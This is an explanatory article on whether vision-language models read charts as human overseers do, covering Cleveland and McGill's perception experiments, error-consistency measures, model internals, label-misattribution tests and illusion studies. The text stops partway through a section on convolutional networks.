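# Do multimodal AI models read charts the way human overseers do?

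## How people read charts, and how a model can be compared with them

People who oversee AI systems often use charts of error rates by month, incidents by product or costs by department to decide whether a system may keep running. AI models now read the same charts, and sometimes also draw and summarise them. Researchers have therefore begun to compare how people and models read charts, using methods that statisticians and psychologists first developed to study people.

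A bank might use an AI system to screen loan applications. The human overseer, the person who must check or approve what the system does, receives a monthly report with a bar chart of wrongly rejected applications at each branch. She judges that one bar is about 45 percent as tall as another. The bank also asks a vision-language model to make the same comparison from the image, and it answers 40 percent, which is correct. The model was more accurate on this chart, but the bank has learned little from the result. It does not know whether the model would also do better on a pie chart, whether the model misreads charts that the overseer finds easy, or whether the model could have predicted that she would read 45 percent.

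A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, so a user can paste in a chart and ask about it. Unless the model has a separate tool for measuring pixels, it answers directly from the image, the question and what it learned in training.

Guo, Kang and colleagues (2024) made a comparison similar to the bank's in *Understanding Graphical Perception in Data Visualization through Zero-shot Prompting of Vision-Language Models*. They redrew the charts from two well-known experiments on people and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. As in the original experiments, they asked which of two marked shapes was smaller and what percentage it was of the larger.

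Comparisons of how people and models read charts start with people because nearly all knowledge about good chart design is based on human readers. In *Toward a Machine Bertin*, Keith-Norambuena (2026) points out that every chart design guideline, from the preference for bars over pies to the choice of colour scales, is a claim about human vision. (The title refers to Jacques Bertin, who published a classic catalogue of the visual properties of chart marks in 1967.) AI systems now interpret screenshots of dashboards and automated reports, and a chart that is easy for a person to read may not be easy for a model.

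### The experiments of Cleveland and McGill

In the early 1980s, most advice on making charts was based on taste and custom. William Cleveland and Robert McGill, two statisticians at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tried to base it on measurement instead. *Graphical Perception* (Cleveland and McGill, 1984) defines its title term as the visual decoding of information from graphs. Cleveland and McGill proposed that a person reads a value off a chart by performing one or more simple perceptual tasks. The tasks depend on the visual encoding, which is the property of a mark that carries the value. An ordinary bar chart encodes the value in the position of the bar's end along the axis, a pie chart mainly in the angle of the slice, a bubble chart in the area of the circle, and a shaded map in the darkness of each region.

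Cleveland and McGill listed ten such tasks and proposed an order, from the most accurate to the least:

1. position along a common scale, such as the tops of bars that share one axis
2. position along identical scales that do not line up, such as the same axis repeated in separate panels
3. length, direction and angle
4. area
5. volume and curvature
6. shading and colour saturation

They based this hypothesized order partly on older work in psychophysics, the study of how physical magnitudes relate to perceived ones. A standard result is the power law, under which perceived magnitude equals a constant times the actual magnitude raised to some exponent. With an exponent of 1, an object twice as large looks twice as large. Experiments tend to give exponents close to 1 for length, lower ones for area and lower still for volume. If the exponent for area were 0.7, a circle with twice the area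 of its neighbour would look only about 1.6 times as large. The exponent also varies from person to person, so a designer cannot simply enlarge the circles to compensate.

Two experiments then tested the upper part of the list. The first compared position with length. Each chart showed two groups of bars or two stacked bars, with dots marking the two bars or segments to compare. The subject said which was smaller and then estimated what percentage it was of the larger. The instructions were to make "a quick visual judgment" and not to measure with a pencil or a finger.

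Cleveland and McGill chose ten pairs of values, with ratios between 18 and 83 percent, and drew each pair in five arrangements, making 50 charts. In three arrangements, the marked pieces stood on the same baseline, so subjects could compare the positions of their tops. In the other two, the pieces were upper segments of stacked bars and started at different heights, so subjects could compare only their lengths. Because the ratios were the same in all five arrangements, any difference in accuracy had to come from the arrangement.

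The second experiment compared position with angle. Subjects saw ten sets of five numbers, each set once as a bar chart and once as a pie chart, and estimated what percentage each of the four smaller values was of the largest. The two experiments had 55 and 54 subjects, and 51 remained in each after Cleveland and McGill removed those who had clearly not followed the instructions. Subjects with technical jobs and those with no technical background did not differ detectably in accuracy.

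To score an answer, Cleveland and McGill used the formula

log error = log₂( |judged percent − true percent| + 1/8 )

The bars around the difference mean that only its size counts, not its direction. The overseer at the bank judged 45 percent where the truth was 40, so the difference is 5. Adding 1/8 gives 5.125, whose base-2 logarithm is about 2.36. The eighth is added to handle answers that are exactly or almost exactly right, because zero has no logarithm and the logarithms of very small numbers would distort the scale. The model's perfect answer of 40 percent gets a log error of −3, the lowest possible score. The error roughly doubles with each additional unit on the scale, so an answer 10 points off scores about 3.34 and one 20 points off scores about 4.33.

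Subjects judged position most accurately in both experiments. Average errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large for length as for position, depending on the arrangements compared, and 1.96 times as large for angle. When subjects compared the top segments of two stacked bars, their mean log error was 2.36, the same as the overseer's. Converted back from the log scale, this is a typical error of about 5 percentage points. In the easiest arrangement, with two bars side by side on one baseline, the typical error was about 2.5 points.

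The gap between position judgments and length or angle judgments was wider for large errors than for average errors. Cleveland and McGill counted log errors above 4, or answers more than about 16 points off. These occurred 5.3 times as often for length as for position, and 7.3 times as often for angle as for position. Part of the error came from a consistent bias, because people judging length or angle tended to underestimate true percentages between about 25 and 50. Subjects rarely failed the simpler question of which piece was smaller, answering it incorrectly only four times in the whole position-length experiment.

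The results also complicated the theory, because "position along a common scale" covers a range of difficulty. Among the three position tasks, accuracy fell as the marked bars stood further apart, even though the bars always shared one baseline.

The lower ranks of the list had much less evidence to support them. The 1984 experiments tested only position, length and angle. *An experiment in graphical perception*, a follow-up by the same two statisticians, measured six basic judgments and again found position most accurate, followed by length, then angle and slope, with area last. Neither set of results included colour or shading, so only the upper part of the familiar ranking "from position down to colour" is based on measurements, and the bottom is informed conjecture. Cleveland and McGill did not see accuracy as the whole purpose of a chart, and they agreed that a table would serve better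 if the aim were only to convey exact numbers. They assumed that encodings people judge more accurately also make patterns easier to see.

### Replication, and the differences between people

In the best-known repetition of these experiments, *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, Heer and Bostock (2010) tested whether workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks, could replace laboratory subjects. They redrew the five arrangements of the position-length experiment and added pie charts and bubble charts. They made ten charts of each kind, 70 in all, and had 50 people judge each chart for five cents a judgment. Of the 3,481 responses, only 14 (0.4 percent) named the wrong mark as the smaller.

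The five original tasks ranked in the same order. The online subjects judged length somewhat more accurately than the 1984 subjects had, but they still judged position clearly more accurately than length. The two additions allowed a fairer test of angle, because the original pie-chart experiment had used a different format and its errors were not comparable with those for length. Subjects judged area less accurately than angle, as the theory predicted, and both less accurately than position. They did not judge angle less accurately than length. This result is compatible with the 1984 list, which gives angle and length the same rank, but it does not support the finer order that puts length first.

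Before their main study, Heer and Bostock ran a pilot without a qualification test. More than 10 percent of the answers were unusable, mostly, they believed, because people had misunderstood the task. Adding a short test with example charts solved the problem. Testing a model requires the same care, since a low score can come from a misunderstood question rather than poor vision.

*Let's Get Vysical* (Xu, Williams and Wall, 2023), a much smaller study, provides a rare measurement for shading. It compared charts on a screen with raised charts read by touch, and its 12 students judged ratios in six encodings. On the screen, position on a common scale again had the lowest error, but length and non-aligned position swapped places in the ranking, and so did curvature and shading, with shading the more accurate of the two. This is weak evidence against the exact order, because the study had only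 12 participants and the differences among the top three encodings were small. It does support the coarser claim that position and length are easier to judge than curvature and shading.

All these rankings describe averages over people. In *The Risks of Ranking*, Davis, Pu and colleagues asked how well the average describes individuals, which required far more answers per person than earlier studies had collected. Each of their 109 participants judged 1,200 charts, taking 2 hours and 40 minutes on average. The charts combined four types (bar, pie, stacked bar and bubble) with 20 ratios, and each combination appeared 15 times. The resulting 130,800 judgments were enough to separate a person's lasting strengths from the variation in single answers.

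On average, participants' accuracy followed the familiar order: bar charts were best, then pie, stacked bar and bubble charts. But Davis and colleagues estimate that only about 22 percent of people follow this order individually. Between 20 and 25 percent do better with some other chart type than with bars. Switching from a bar chart to a pie chart lowered the average participant's accuracy by about 2 percentage points. The standard deviation between people, which measures how far individuals typically lie from the average, was also about 2 points, so changing the reader could affect accuracy as much as changing the chart.

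At 22 percent, the usual order is still the most common of the 24 possible orders of four chart types. The averages for pie, stacked bar and bubble charts are also within about a point of each other, so two people can have different orders without reading charts very differently. The advantage of bars is more reliable than the order of the other three. People who were good at one chart type also tended to be good at the others, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 for most pairs, but only about 0.3 between stacked bars and bubbles.

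Davis and colleagues also criticise the log error because it hides how large the differences are in practice. Cleveland and McGill adopted it because it made their data easier to analyse. The median error in the new study was around 5 percentage points for every chart type. Davis and colleagues advise designers to choose bars when two extra points of precision matter, and otherwise to give more weight to other considerations.

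An AI model that reproduced the average human ranking exactly would still rank the charts differently from nearly four people in five, so the average does not represent most individual readers. People also round their answers, and about 70 percent of the answers in this study were multiples of 5. If a model's answers do not cluster in this way, it differs from people, but the difference has little to do with vision.

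### Three meanings of "the same way"

The claim that a model reads charts the way people do can mean at least three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

One meaning is that the model is as accurate as people over a set of charts, either getting as many answers right or having the same average error. Most tests of AI models report this kind of overall score, and for some purposes it is all that matters. If the bank only wants a number off a chart, it can choose whichever reader is more accurate. But an overall score doesn't show which charts were misread. The overseer and the model could each read 80 percent of the bank's charts correctly and misread entirely different ones.

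The claim can also mean that the model and people make errors on the same items, which requires comparing them chart by chart. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) traces this idea to the psychologist David Green. He argued in the 1960s that a theory of perception should predict a person's response to each individual stimulus, and that accuracy would stop being a useful measure once theories became good enough.

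The strongest version of the claim is about the internal process, the steps a reader takes to get from the image to the answer. An overseer may compare the heights of two bars while a model reads the numbers printed above them. If both answer 40 percent, their answers don't show that they used different methods. The difference would only appear on a chart without printed numbers, or on one where the numbers and the bars disagree.

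Shared errors are evidence, but not proof, that two readers use the same process. Geirhos and colleagues describe them as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy. They give the example of the sorting programs Quicksort and Mergesort, which always return the same list but use different steps. Two readers could likewise fail on the same charts for different reasons, for instance because one cannot tell two similar colours apart and the other loses track of the legend. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compare vision models with human data on how people group coloured marks and shapes. They also write that agreement in behaviour does not imply that a model has human-like mechanisms.

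Whether a model can predict how people will read a chart is a separate question from whether it reads the chart as they do. For example, a model might read a chart with a cut-off axis perfectly and still correctly predict that most people will overestimate a difference in it. A model might also make many of the same errors as people without being able to predict when people will make them.

### Measuring errors on the same items

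Counting how often two readers agree is not enough to show that they find the same charts difficult. Two readers who are each right 95 percent of the time will agree on most charts even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. Error consistency, the measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced for comparing people with image-recognition systems, subtracts this chance agreement. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists have used since 1960 to check whether two raters agree, to the question of whether each reader was right or wrong:

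kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items on which both readers are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share that two unrelated readers with the same accuracies would reach. If their accuracies are p and q, it equals pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. A kappa of 1 means the two readers are right and wrong on exactly the same items, 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts, and a negative value means they agree less than chance predicts.

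Suppose people, treated as a single reader (for example, by taking the majority answer), get eight of ten charts right and miss charts 3 and 7. A model that also gets eight right has an expected agreement with them, by chance, of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the model misses the same two charts, it agrees with people on all ten, and kappa is (1 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 1. If it misses two other charts, it differs from people on four charts and agrees on six, and kappa is (0.6 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25. The model's accuracy is 80 percent in both cases. The table adds three more models.

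| Model | Charts missed | Accuracy | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 7 | 80% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| B | 3 and 5 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| C | 1 and 5 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| D | 3 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| E | none | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Models D and E show a weakness of the measure. D's only mistake is one that people also make, yet D cannot score above 0.62 because it is more accurate than they are. E makes no mistakes and scores 0. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that kappa is always 0 when exactly one of the two readers is perfect. When both are perfect, kappa is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Geirhos and colleagues had presented error consistency as a score disentangled from accuracy, and they inferred from a value of zero that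 two readers do not use the same strategy. That inference is safe only if both readers make a fair number of errors. As models come to outperform people on a chart test, the arithmetic alone will lower their kappa.

Klein and colleagues explain kappa for two equally accurate readers by supposing that one copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some items and answers independently on the rest. Kappa is then the share of items copied, so Model B's 0.38 would correspond to copying on a little more than a third of the charts. Klein and colleagues also recommend using items that people get right about half the time. With such items, kappa keeps this meaning even for models of very different accuracy. Charts made for a general audience are usually easier than that, so a researcher who follows this advice has to select or design unusually hard ones.

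The measure also does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If the true ratio is 40 percent, a person who answers 60 and a model that answers 20 are counted as agreeing because both are wrong, though the two mistakes could lead an overseer to opposite decisions. Ratio estimates are also rarely exactly right, so someone has to decide how close an estimate must be to count as correct, and kappa will change with that choice. An alternative is to keep the estimates as numbers and check whether the model's errors are large on the same charts as the average human error, and in the same direction.

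Whether a high kappa is desirable depends on the model's job. A designer who uses a model in place of human test readers wants it to fail where they would fail, so model A is ideal and model E is of little use. An overseer who uses a model to check their own reading wants it to fail on different charts than they do. With model A, both the overseer and the model misread charts 3 and 7, and they don't disagree, so the overseer has no reason to recheck. With model C, at least one of the two is right on every chart, and the overseer can recheck the four charts on which they disagree. Geirhos and colleagues make the related point that combining several models helps most when their errors are independent.

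### How much agreement to expect

People do not agree perfectly with one another, so a kappa of 1 is the wrong target for a model meant to resemble them. The usual standard for judging a model's score is the agreement between people, called the human ceiling.

One way to obtain the human ceiling is to calculate kappa for every pair of people who answered the same items and take the mean. In an experiment that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, ten people identified objects in 1,280 photographs altered to give each object the surface texture of a different one. The mean kappa between two people was 0.331, where 1 is perfect agreement. Between people and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, it was 0.068, about a fifth of the human ceiling. Two networks of different design reached 0.711 with each other, far more than two people did. These networks date from 2020 or earlier and could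 only label photographs, so their scores don't show how today's vision-language models read charts.

Athreya and Malladi take their ceiling from ten observers in the same way. They score the model against the share of observers who got each item right instead of a single human answer. If seven of the ten recognised an object, a model that recognises it agrees with seven of them and disagrees with three. Unlike a majority vote, this score reflects how much people disagree on each item.

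The other common method is split-half reliability. It suits studies that compare a model with a group average, for example by checking whether the questions many people get wrong are also hard for the model. The researcher randomly divides the participants into two halves, calculates the share of each half that answered each question correctly, and correlates the two lists. A correlation near 1 means the two halves find the same questions hard. Because the result depends on how the participants are divided, the researcher repeats this many times and averages the correlations. Half a group gives a noisier average than the whole group, so researchers often apply a standard correction, 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between halves. This turns a correlation of 0.80 into 0.89 for the full group. According to Athreya and Malladi, CHART-6, a comparison of people and models on six visualization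 literacy tests, uses a split-half ceiling.

The two ceilings can differ greatly for the same people. Averaging over many participants cancels out individual slips and preferences, so split-half reliability can be close to 1 even when any two participants agree only modestly. A model that matches the group average therefore does not necessarily resemble any one person, which is the problem Davis and colleagues found with rankings. The pairwise figure is also not a strict ceiling, because a model can agree with individuals slightly more than they agree with each other. This can happen when the model follows the consensus closely, since personal noise then affects only one side of each comparison instead of both.

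All these scores are noisy when there are few items. In the example with ten charts, two unrelated readers who each miss two charts would have no miss in common about 62 percent of the time, and would then score −0.25 by chance. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means they repeatedly draw a new set of items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa to see how much it varies. In their simulations, the range containing 95 percent of the results was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, and wider for readers who were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Most visualization literacy tests have a few dozen questions. When Klein and colleagues applied their method to published comparisons of people and image-recognition models, the general gap between people and models held up, but many of the reported differences between models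 were too small to distinguish from chance.

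## How a model gets from a chart image to an answer

A vision-language model answers a question about a chart in several steps, and it can lose information or make a mistake at any of them. Suppose the bank's chart is a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with one bar for each branch and a vertical axis marked in tens. The bank asks a model how many applications the northern branch wrongly rejected, and the correct answer is 40.

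### From pixels to an answer

Software often shrinks a chart image before the model receives it. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, Claude models from version 4.7 on accept this screenshot at full size, while older ones reduce it to 1,456 by 819 pixels. The older models reduce a screenshot from a 4K monitor, 3,840 pixels wide, to the same size, so two bars whose heights differ by 10 pixels on the monitor differ by less than 4 in the image the model receives.

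The software next divides the image into square patches. Anthropic uses patches of 28 by 28 pixels, so the bank's chart at full size becomes 69 columns and 39 rows, or 2,691 patches. OpenAI uses 32 by 32 pixels for GPT-6 Astra. The top of a bar usually falls inside a patch, but this doesn't limit the model to reading the bar's height in steps of 28 pixels, because a colour patch of that size contains 2,352 numbers, which vary with the position of the bar's edge.

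The vision encoder converts each patch of the image into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its layers also mix information between patches, so the vector for the top of a bar can reflect what is around it. A smaller network then converts the vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, and many models merge neighbouring patches along the way. The language model processes the image vectors together with the question and produces its answer one token (a word, part of a word or a digit) at a time.

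Researchers can inspect these steps only in models whose internal values they can access. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) traced the steps in two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. They drew 500 plain bar charts with made-up names and asked the models for the exact value of one bar at a time. Both models answered about 97 percent of the questions correctly.

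Their method, activation patching, starts with two charts that differ in one respect, such as the height of the bar in question. The researcher runs the model on both, copies part of its internal state from the first run into the second, and checks how far the answer moves back towards the first chart's value:

R = (M_patched − M_changed) / (M_original − M_changed)

M is how strongly the model prefers the original answer over the changed one, measured after patching, on the changed chart, and on the original chart. R is 0 if the copied state has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the original preference. Copying the tokens around the top of the bar gave an R of 0.78 in Qwen and 0.94 in InternVL. Copying the unchanged body of the bar gave only 0.33 and 0.49, although the body covered about twice as many tokens.

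Niu and Zhu's team also tested whether the models combine a bar's height with the scale of the axis. For example, a bar on one chart has a value of 20. On a second chart, the bar is one tick taller and has a value of 25. A third chart has the same bar as the first, but its axis values are doubled, so the bar's value is 40. The team copied the bar from the second chart and the axis from the third into the model's run on the first. A model that combines height and scale should then answer 50, which is not the bar's value on any of the three charts. InternVL ranked the combined value first among four candidate answers in 99.6 percent of cases, and Qwen did so in 90.8 percent.

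A person also has to relate the end of the bar to the axis, but Niu and colleagues tested no people. They also do not claim that the models first measure the bar's height and then apply the scale. They analysed only charts that both models read correctly, so their results help explain successful readings but not errors.

### Printed labels and unlabelled bars

If the chart has the number 40 printed above the northern branch's bar, the model can answer by recognising the digits and matching them to the right branch, without judging the bar's height. If the number isn't printed, the model has to locate the top of the bar and estimate where it falls between the tick marks. The error from estimating is usually small, but taking a number from the wrong bar can produce an error of any size.

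Developers warn about the geometric part of chart reading in their guides. Anthropic describes Claude's localization of objects as approximate, and OpenAI lists precise localization among its models' weaknesses, along with graphs in which colours or line styles vary. Instructions can also make a model read labels instead of estimating values. *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes chart-reading rules under which a model uses the nearest labelled gridline and does not estimate between lines. A model that followed them would read a bar of 43 as 40 on the bank's chart. Its answers would cluster on round numbers, as people's do, but only because of the rules.

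A model can also read a label correctly but answer wrongly because it attaches the label to the wrong mark. *TerraArt* (Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu, 2026) tested this with contour plots, in which each line joins points of equal value, like the height lines on a hiking map. Each plot had a marked point and two printed values, each on its own line. The model had to say whether the value at the point was higher or lower than most of the values around it. The plots came in two versions with identical lines and values. In one, the number nearest the point belonged to the innermost labelled line around it. In the other, it belonged to the next line outward, and a reader who assigned it to the inner line would get the wrong answer.

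| Model | Nearest number on the inner line | Nearest number on the next line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% correct | 59% correct |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 48% |

Misread digits do not explain most of this drop. Kawakatsu and colleagues had ten open models copy out the printed values, and in most of those they could analyse, accuracy still fell on plots where the model had copied both values correctly. Two members of the team answered a sample of the questions without seeing the solutions and got 107 of 108 right. They had designed the task, so they don't represent ordinary readers, but their result shows that the plots contain enough information for a careful person to answer correctly.

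The same placement of labels lowered accuracy on scatter plots with named groups, which are closer to what an overseer sees. Its effect in practice is less clear. On maps with ordinary label placement, only one of the ten open models did significantly worse at points where the nearest label belonged to another line, though all ten were already fairly inaccurate on these maps.

### Cropping tools and code

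Some models can call tools while they work on an image. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes a zoom tool that crops a rectangle specified by the model and returns it as an additional image, which is split into patches and encoded like the first. If the tool crops from the full-size file, the crop restores detail that was lost when the image was shrunk. But a close-up of the top of a bar may leave out the axis, so the model still has to relate the close-up to the whole chart.

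Zooming in had mixed effects in the contour experiment. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on the difficult plots rose from 59 to 99 percent when it received a magnified crop, but only to 81 percent when Kawakatsu and colleagues enlarged the whole image by the same factor. The crop may therefore have helped mainly by removing distant lines. The two Claude models improved with the crop, but they and the open models still did worse on the difficult plots than on the easy ones.

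Code changes the process more. A model with a code interpreter can write a program that opens the image file and finds the rows of pixels where the bar and the tick marks lie. If the axis has 0 at row 900 and 50 at row 400, each unit is 10 pixels high. A bar whose top is at row 500 is 400 pixels tall, so its value is 40. The program measures the height exactly, but the model still has to choose the right bar and the right ticks. It can also mix up two sets of coordinates. As Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains, Claude gives positions in the resized image. On an older model, a point 728 pixels from the left edge of the shrunken screenshot is 960 pixels from the left edge of the original. (Some methods go further and convert the whole chart to a table before answering.)

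Tools don't help much if the model misunderstands which label belongs to which mark. Kawakatsu and colleagues gave five open models a zoom tool, a tool that listed the printed labels with their positions, a code interpreter, and a tool that returned the value of the innermost labelled line around any point the model chose. None of the tools eliminated the drop in accuracy from easy to difficult plots for any of the models. When Gemma-4 31B, an open model from Google, used the last tool, its first query was near the marked point in only 41 of 280 questions. Even when the tool had returned the correct value, Gemma answered 71 percent of the easy plots correctly and 48 percent of the difficult ones.

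Tools also affect what a comparison with people measures. Cleveland and McGill told their subjects not to measure the charts, so a model that counts pixels is doing a different task. Researchers comparing a model's visual judgment with a person's have to switch such tools off, but a bank deciding whether to trust the model's numbers should test it with the tools it will have in use.

### Is the information missing or just unused?

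When a model misreads a chart, the vision encoder may have failed to capture the relevant detail, or the language model may have failed to use it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, call these the vision encoder bottleneck and the extraction bottleneck. They studied CLIP, a widely used encoder trained to match images with captions.

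Liu and colleagues first tested CLIP alone by having it choose the correct caption for a chart from a set that included similar but false ones. On FigureQA, a collection of charts with yes-or-no questions, it chose correctly 48.6 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss. CLIP seemed to have lost the information needed to tell the captions apart. They then connected it to a language model with 13 billion parameters and trained the combination in stages, keeping CLIP frozen.

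| Set-up | FigureQA | Average of ten test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, general image training | 51.2% | 25.9% |
| Original CLIP, plus training on 250,000 chart examples | 78.4% | 53.2% |
| Improved CLIP, plus the same chart training | 86.2% | 56.0% |

The rise from 51.2 to 78.4 percent came without any change to the encoder, so CLIP's vectors must have contained useful information that the language model had not been extracting. Liu and colleagues suggest that the caption test did not detect this information because it compares vectors linearly, while a language model can combine their values in more complicated ways. As a check, they replaced CLIP's learned values with random ones, and the chart training failed.

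The third row shows the effect of a better encoder. Liu and colleagues trained CLIP further on about 8 million captions, including deliberately false ones, which raised scores by another 3 points on average. With a smaller language model, the gain was about 5 points. They conclude that the encoder remains a critical bottleneck, but chart training made a much larger difference in their results. Part of that larger gain may come from practice with the kinds of questions in the tests. The experiments covered only one encoder, which takes 336-by-336-pixel images, far smaller than current commercial models accept.

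For *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) made 768 scatter plots with between 1 and 16 points, each with its own combination of shape and colour. They wrote 3,968 questions about the number of points, the position of one point, the distance between two, the highest or lowest point, and the mean position. Three open models averaged between 55 and 69 percent accuracy. All three counted a single point correctly every time and never counted 16 correctly.

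Tartaglini's team then trained linear probes, simple statistical models that try to predict a fact from a network's internal values. Probes on the vision encoders recovered the points' coordinates with 100 percent accuracy in all three models. Probes on the language models were less accurate, and in LLaVA-OneVision their accuracy dropped sharply and never recovered. When the team supplied the correct coordinates as text, LLaVA-OneVision and LLaMA-3.2 answered many more questions correctly. The team concludes that a main source of error is the handoff between the vision encoder and the language model. However, a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

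Tartaglini and colleagues also showed the models plots of 16 to 128 points and asked about overall patterns, such as the strength of a correlation. The list of correct coordinates made the answers to these questions worse. Two newer commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each gave the positions of single points correctly at least 99.6 percent of the time, but GPT-5 answered only 19.7 percent of the questions about means correctly.

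The two studies differ on how much the encoder matters, probably in part because their charts differ. A few bright shapes at whole-number positions are easier to encode than a crowded chart with small text. The kind of information matters too. Kawakatsu and colleagues used probes to look for the correct answer to the difficult contour plots in the image tokens of three open models. The probes were right at most 59 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. An encoder may record where each mark is but not which label belongs to which line, leaving the language model to work that out. In two of those models, the wrong answer became easier to detect as the model wrote the first sentence that connected the nearby number with the marked point.

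### The Watanabe illusion

The studies so far mainly compare models' answers with the correct answer. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues put the same question to people and models, then searched inside one model for the source of its error, in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026). Their picture shows a short sloping line inside a circle at the lower left and a column of 11 dots at the right edge. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. Participants had to say which dot it would hit, once counting from the top and once from the bottom. The instructions told the models not to use measuring tools.

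Only 6 of the 131 people named the top dot when they counted from the top, and on average they chose a dot between the fourth and fifth. Five models gave the correct answer in 2 of 299 trials. Watanabe and colleagues summarised the two answers in an index:

index = ((dot from top − 1) + (11 − dot from bottom)) / 2

It is 0 if both answers are correct and 10 if both name the bottom dot. The last row of the table, added for comparison, shows a reader who always picks the middle dot.

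| Reader | Mean dot from top (correct: 1) | Mean dot from bottom (correct: 11) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 4.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 7.78 |
| Always the middle dot | 6 | 6 | 5.00 |

People and models all erred downward, but they could not have erred upward because the correct dot was at the top of the column. Three of the five models also scored close to what a reader would score by always picking the middle dot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the line at about the fourth dot when it counted from the top and at about the eighth when it counted from the bottom, so its answers do not seem to come from a single visual impression. For people, research from 1968 found that lines close to horizontal look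 even closer to horizontal than they are, which is independent support for a real illusion. Watanabe and colleagues recommend repeating the test with a correct dot in the middle of the column.

The internal analysis covered only Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Linear probes on its vision encoder recovered the line's angle and the correct dot with average errors of 2.2 degrees and about 0.6 dots. The model's own answers were 4 to 6 dots off. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on dozens of similar pictures with known answers, but their accuracy shows that the encoder captured the slope.

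Watanabe and colleagues then used a logit lens, which converts each layer's state into probabilities for the next word, as if that layer were the last. They started the model's answer with "The line would hit the" and tracked the probability of each digit across the model's 64 layers. The correct digit, 1, was the most likely in layers 35 to 45, at 40 to 50 percent. Its probability fell in later layers, ending at 4 percent, while 5 ended as the most likely digit at 29 percent. When the answer instead began "The topmost dot is the", 1 remained the most likely digit and ended at 94 percent.

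Watanabe and colleagues interpret this as a correct answer that later layers overwrite when the model has to make a visual judgment. They suggest that the model learned the bias from human descriptions of images. But the correct answer was 1 in every trial of this analysis, and a model might favour the digit 1 midway through its layers for reasons unrelated to the line. Testing a picture in which a different dot is correct would help separate the two explanations.

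Prompts had little effect on the error. Without a hint, Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose dot 5.45 on average. The average fell to 5.35 when the question named the Watanabe illusion, to 5.20 when the prompt told the model to ignore prior knowledge and rely on pixel geometry, and to 4.20 when it hinted that such lines usually hit a dot near the top. Only stating the correct answer brought the average close to 1. The models had probably not memorised the illusion, since none of the four that Watanabe and colleagues asked could name it in 80 attempts.

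An overseer who extends a trend line by eye does a similar task, so a shared bias of this kind would matter for charts. But the experiment used a single picture, which was not a chart and had no axes, gridlines or printed values. Those features could reduce the error or introduce different ones.

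## Judging position, length, angle and area

Cleveland and McGill's tasks allow a broader comparison than the Watanabe illusion, because researchers can draw thousands of charts with known ratios and already know roughly how large people's errors are on each type. Since 2018 researchers have tested convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models on these tasks. Convolutional networks and vision transformers cannot take a written question as input, so researchers had to train them on each task with thousands of solved examples. Vision-language models can attempt a task without that training.

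### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network passes small filters over an image and combines what they detect through many layers. In *Evaluating ‘Graphical Perception’ with CNNs*, Haehn, Tompkin and Pfister (2018) trained three of them (LeNet, VGG19 and Xception) and a simpler network without filters. They used black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels with a little random noise, and 60,000 training examples per task. They scored the answers with Cleveland and McGill's log error. Random guessing scores 4.7 or 4.8 on that scale, an error of about 26 percentage points.

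In the simplest tasks, the networks were shown a single mark and had to estimate its length, angle, area or one of six other properties. VGG19 was the most accurate, with an average log error of 0.40, or about 1 point. The networks generally did better than the 25 online workers they were compared with.

The networks differed in which encodings they judged most accurately. VGG19 judged area best, then length, then position on a common scale, and it judged direction worst. Xception judged position and length best and shading and volume worst. A rank correlation measures how similar two orders are, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. The correlation with Cleveland and McGill's list was 0.12 for VGG19 and 0.72 for Xception, although both networks learned from the same kind of images.

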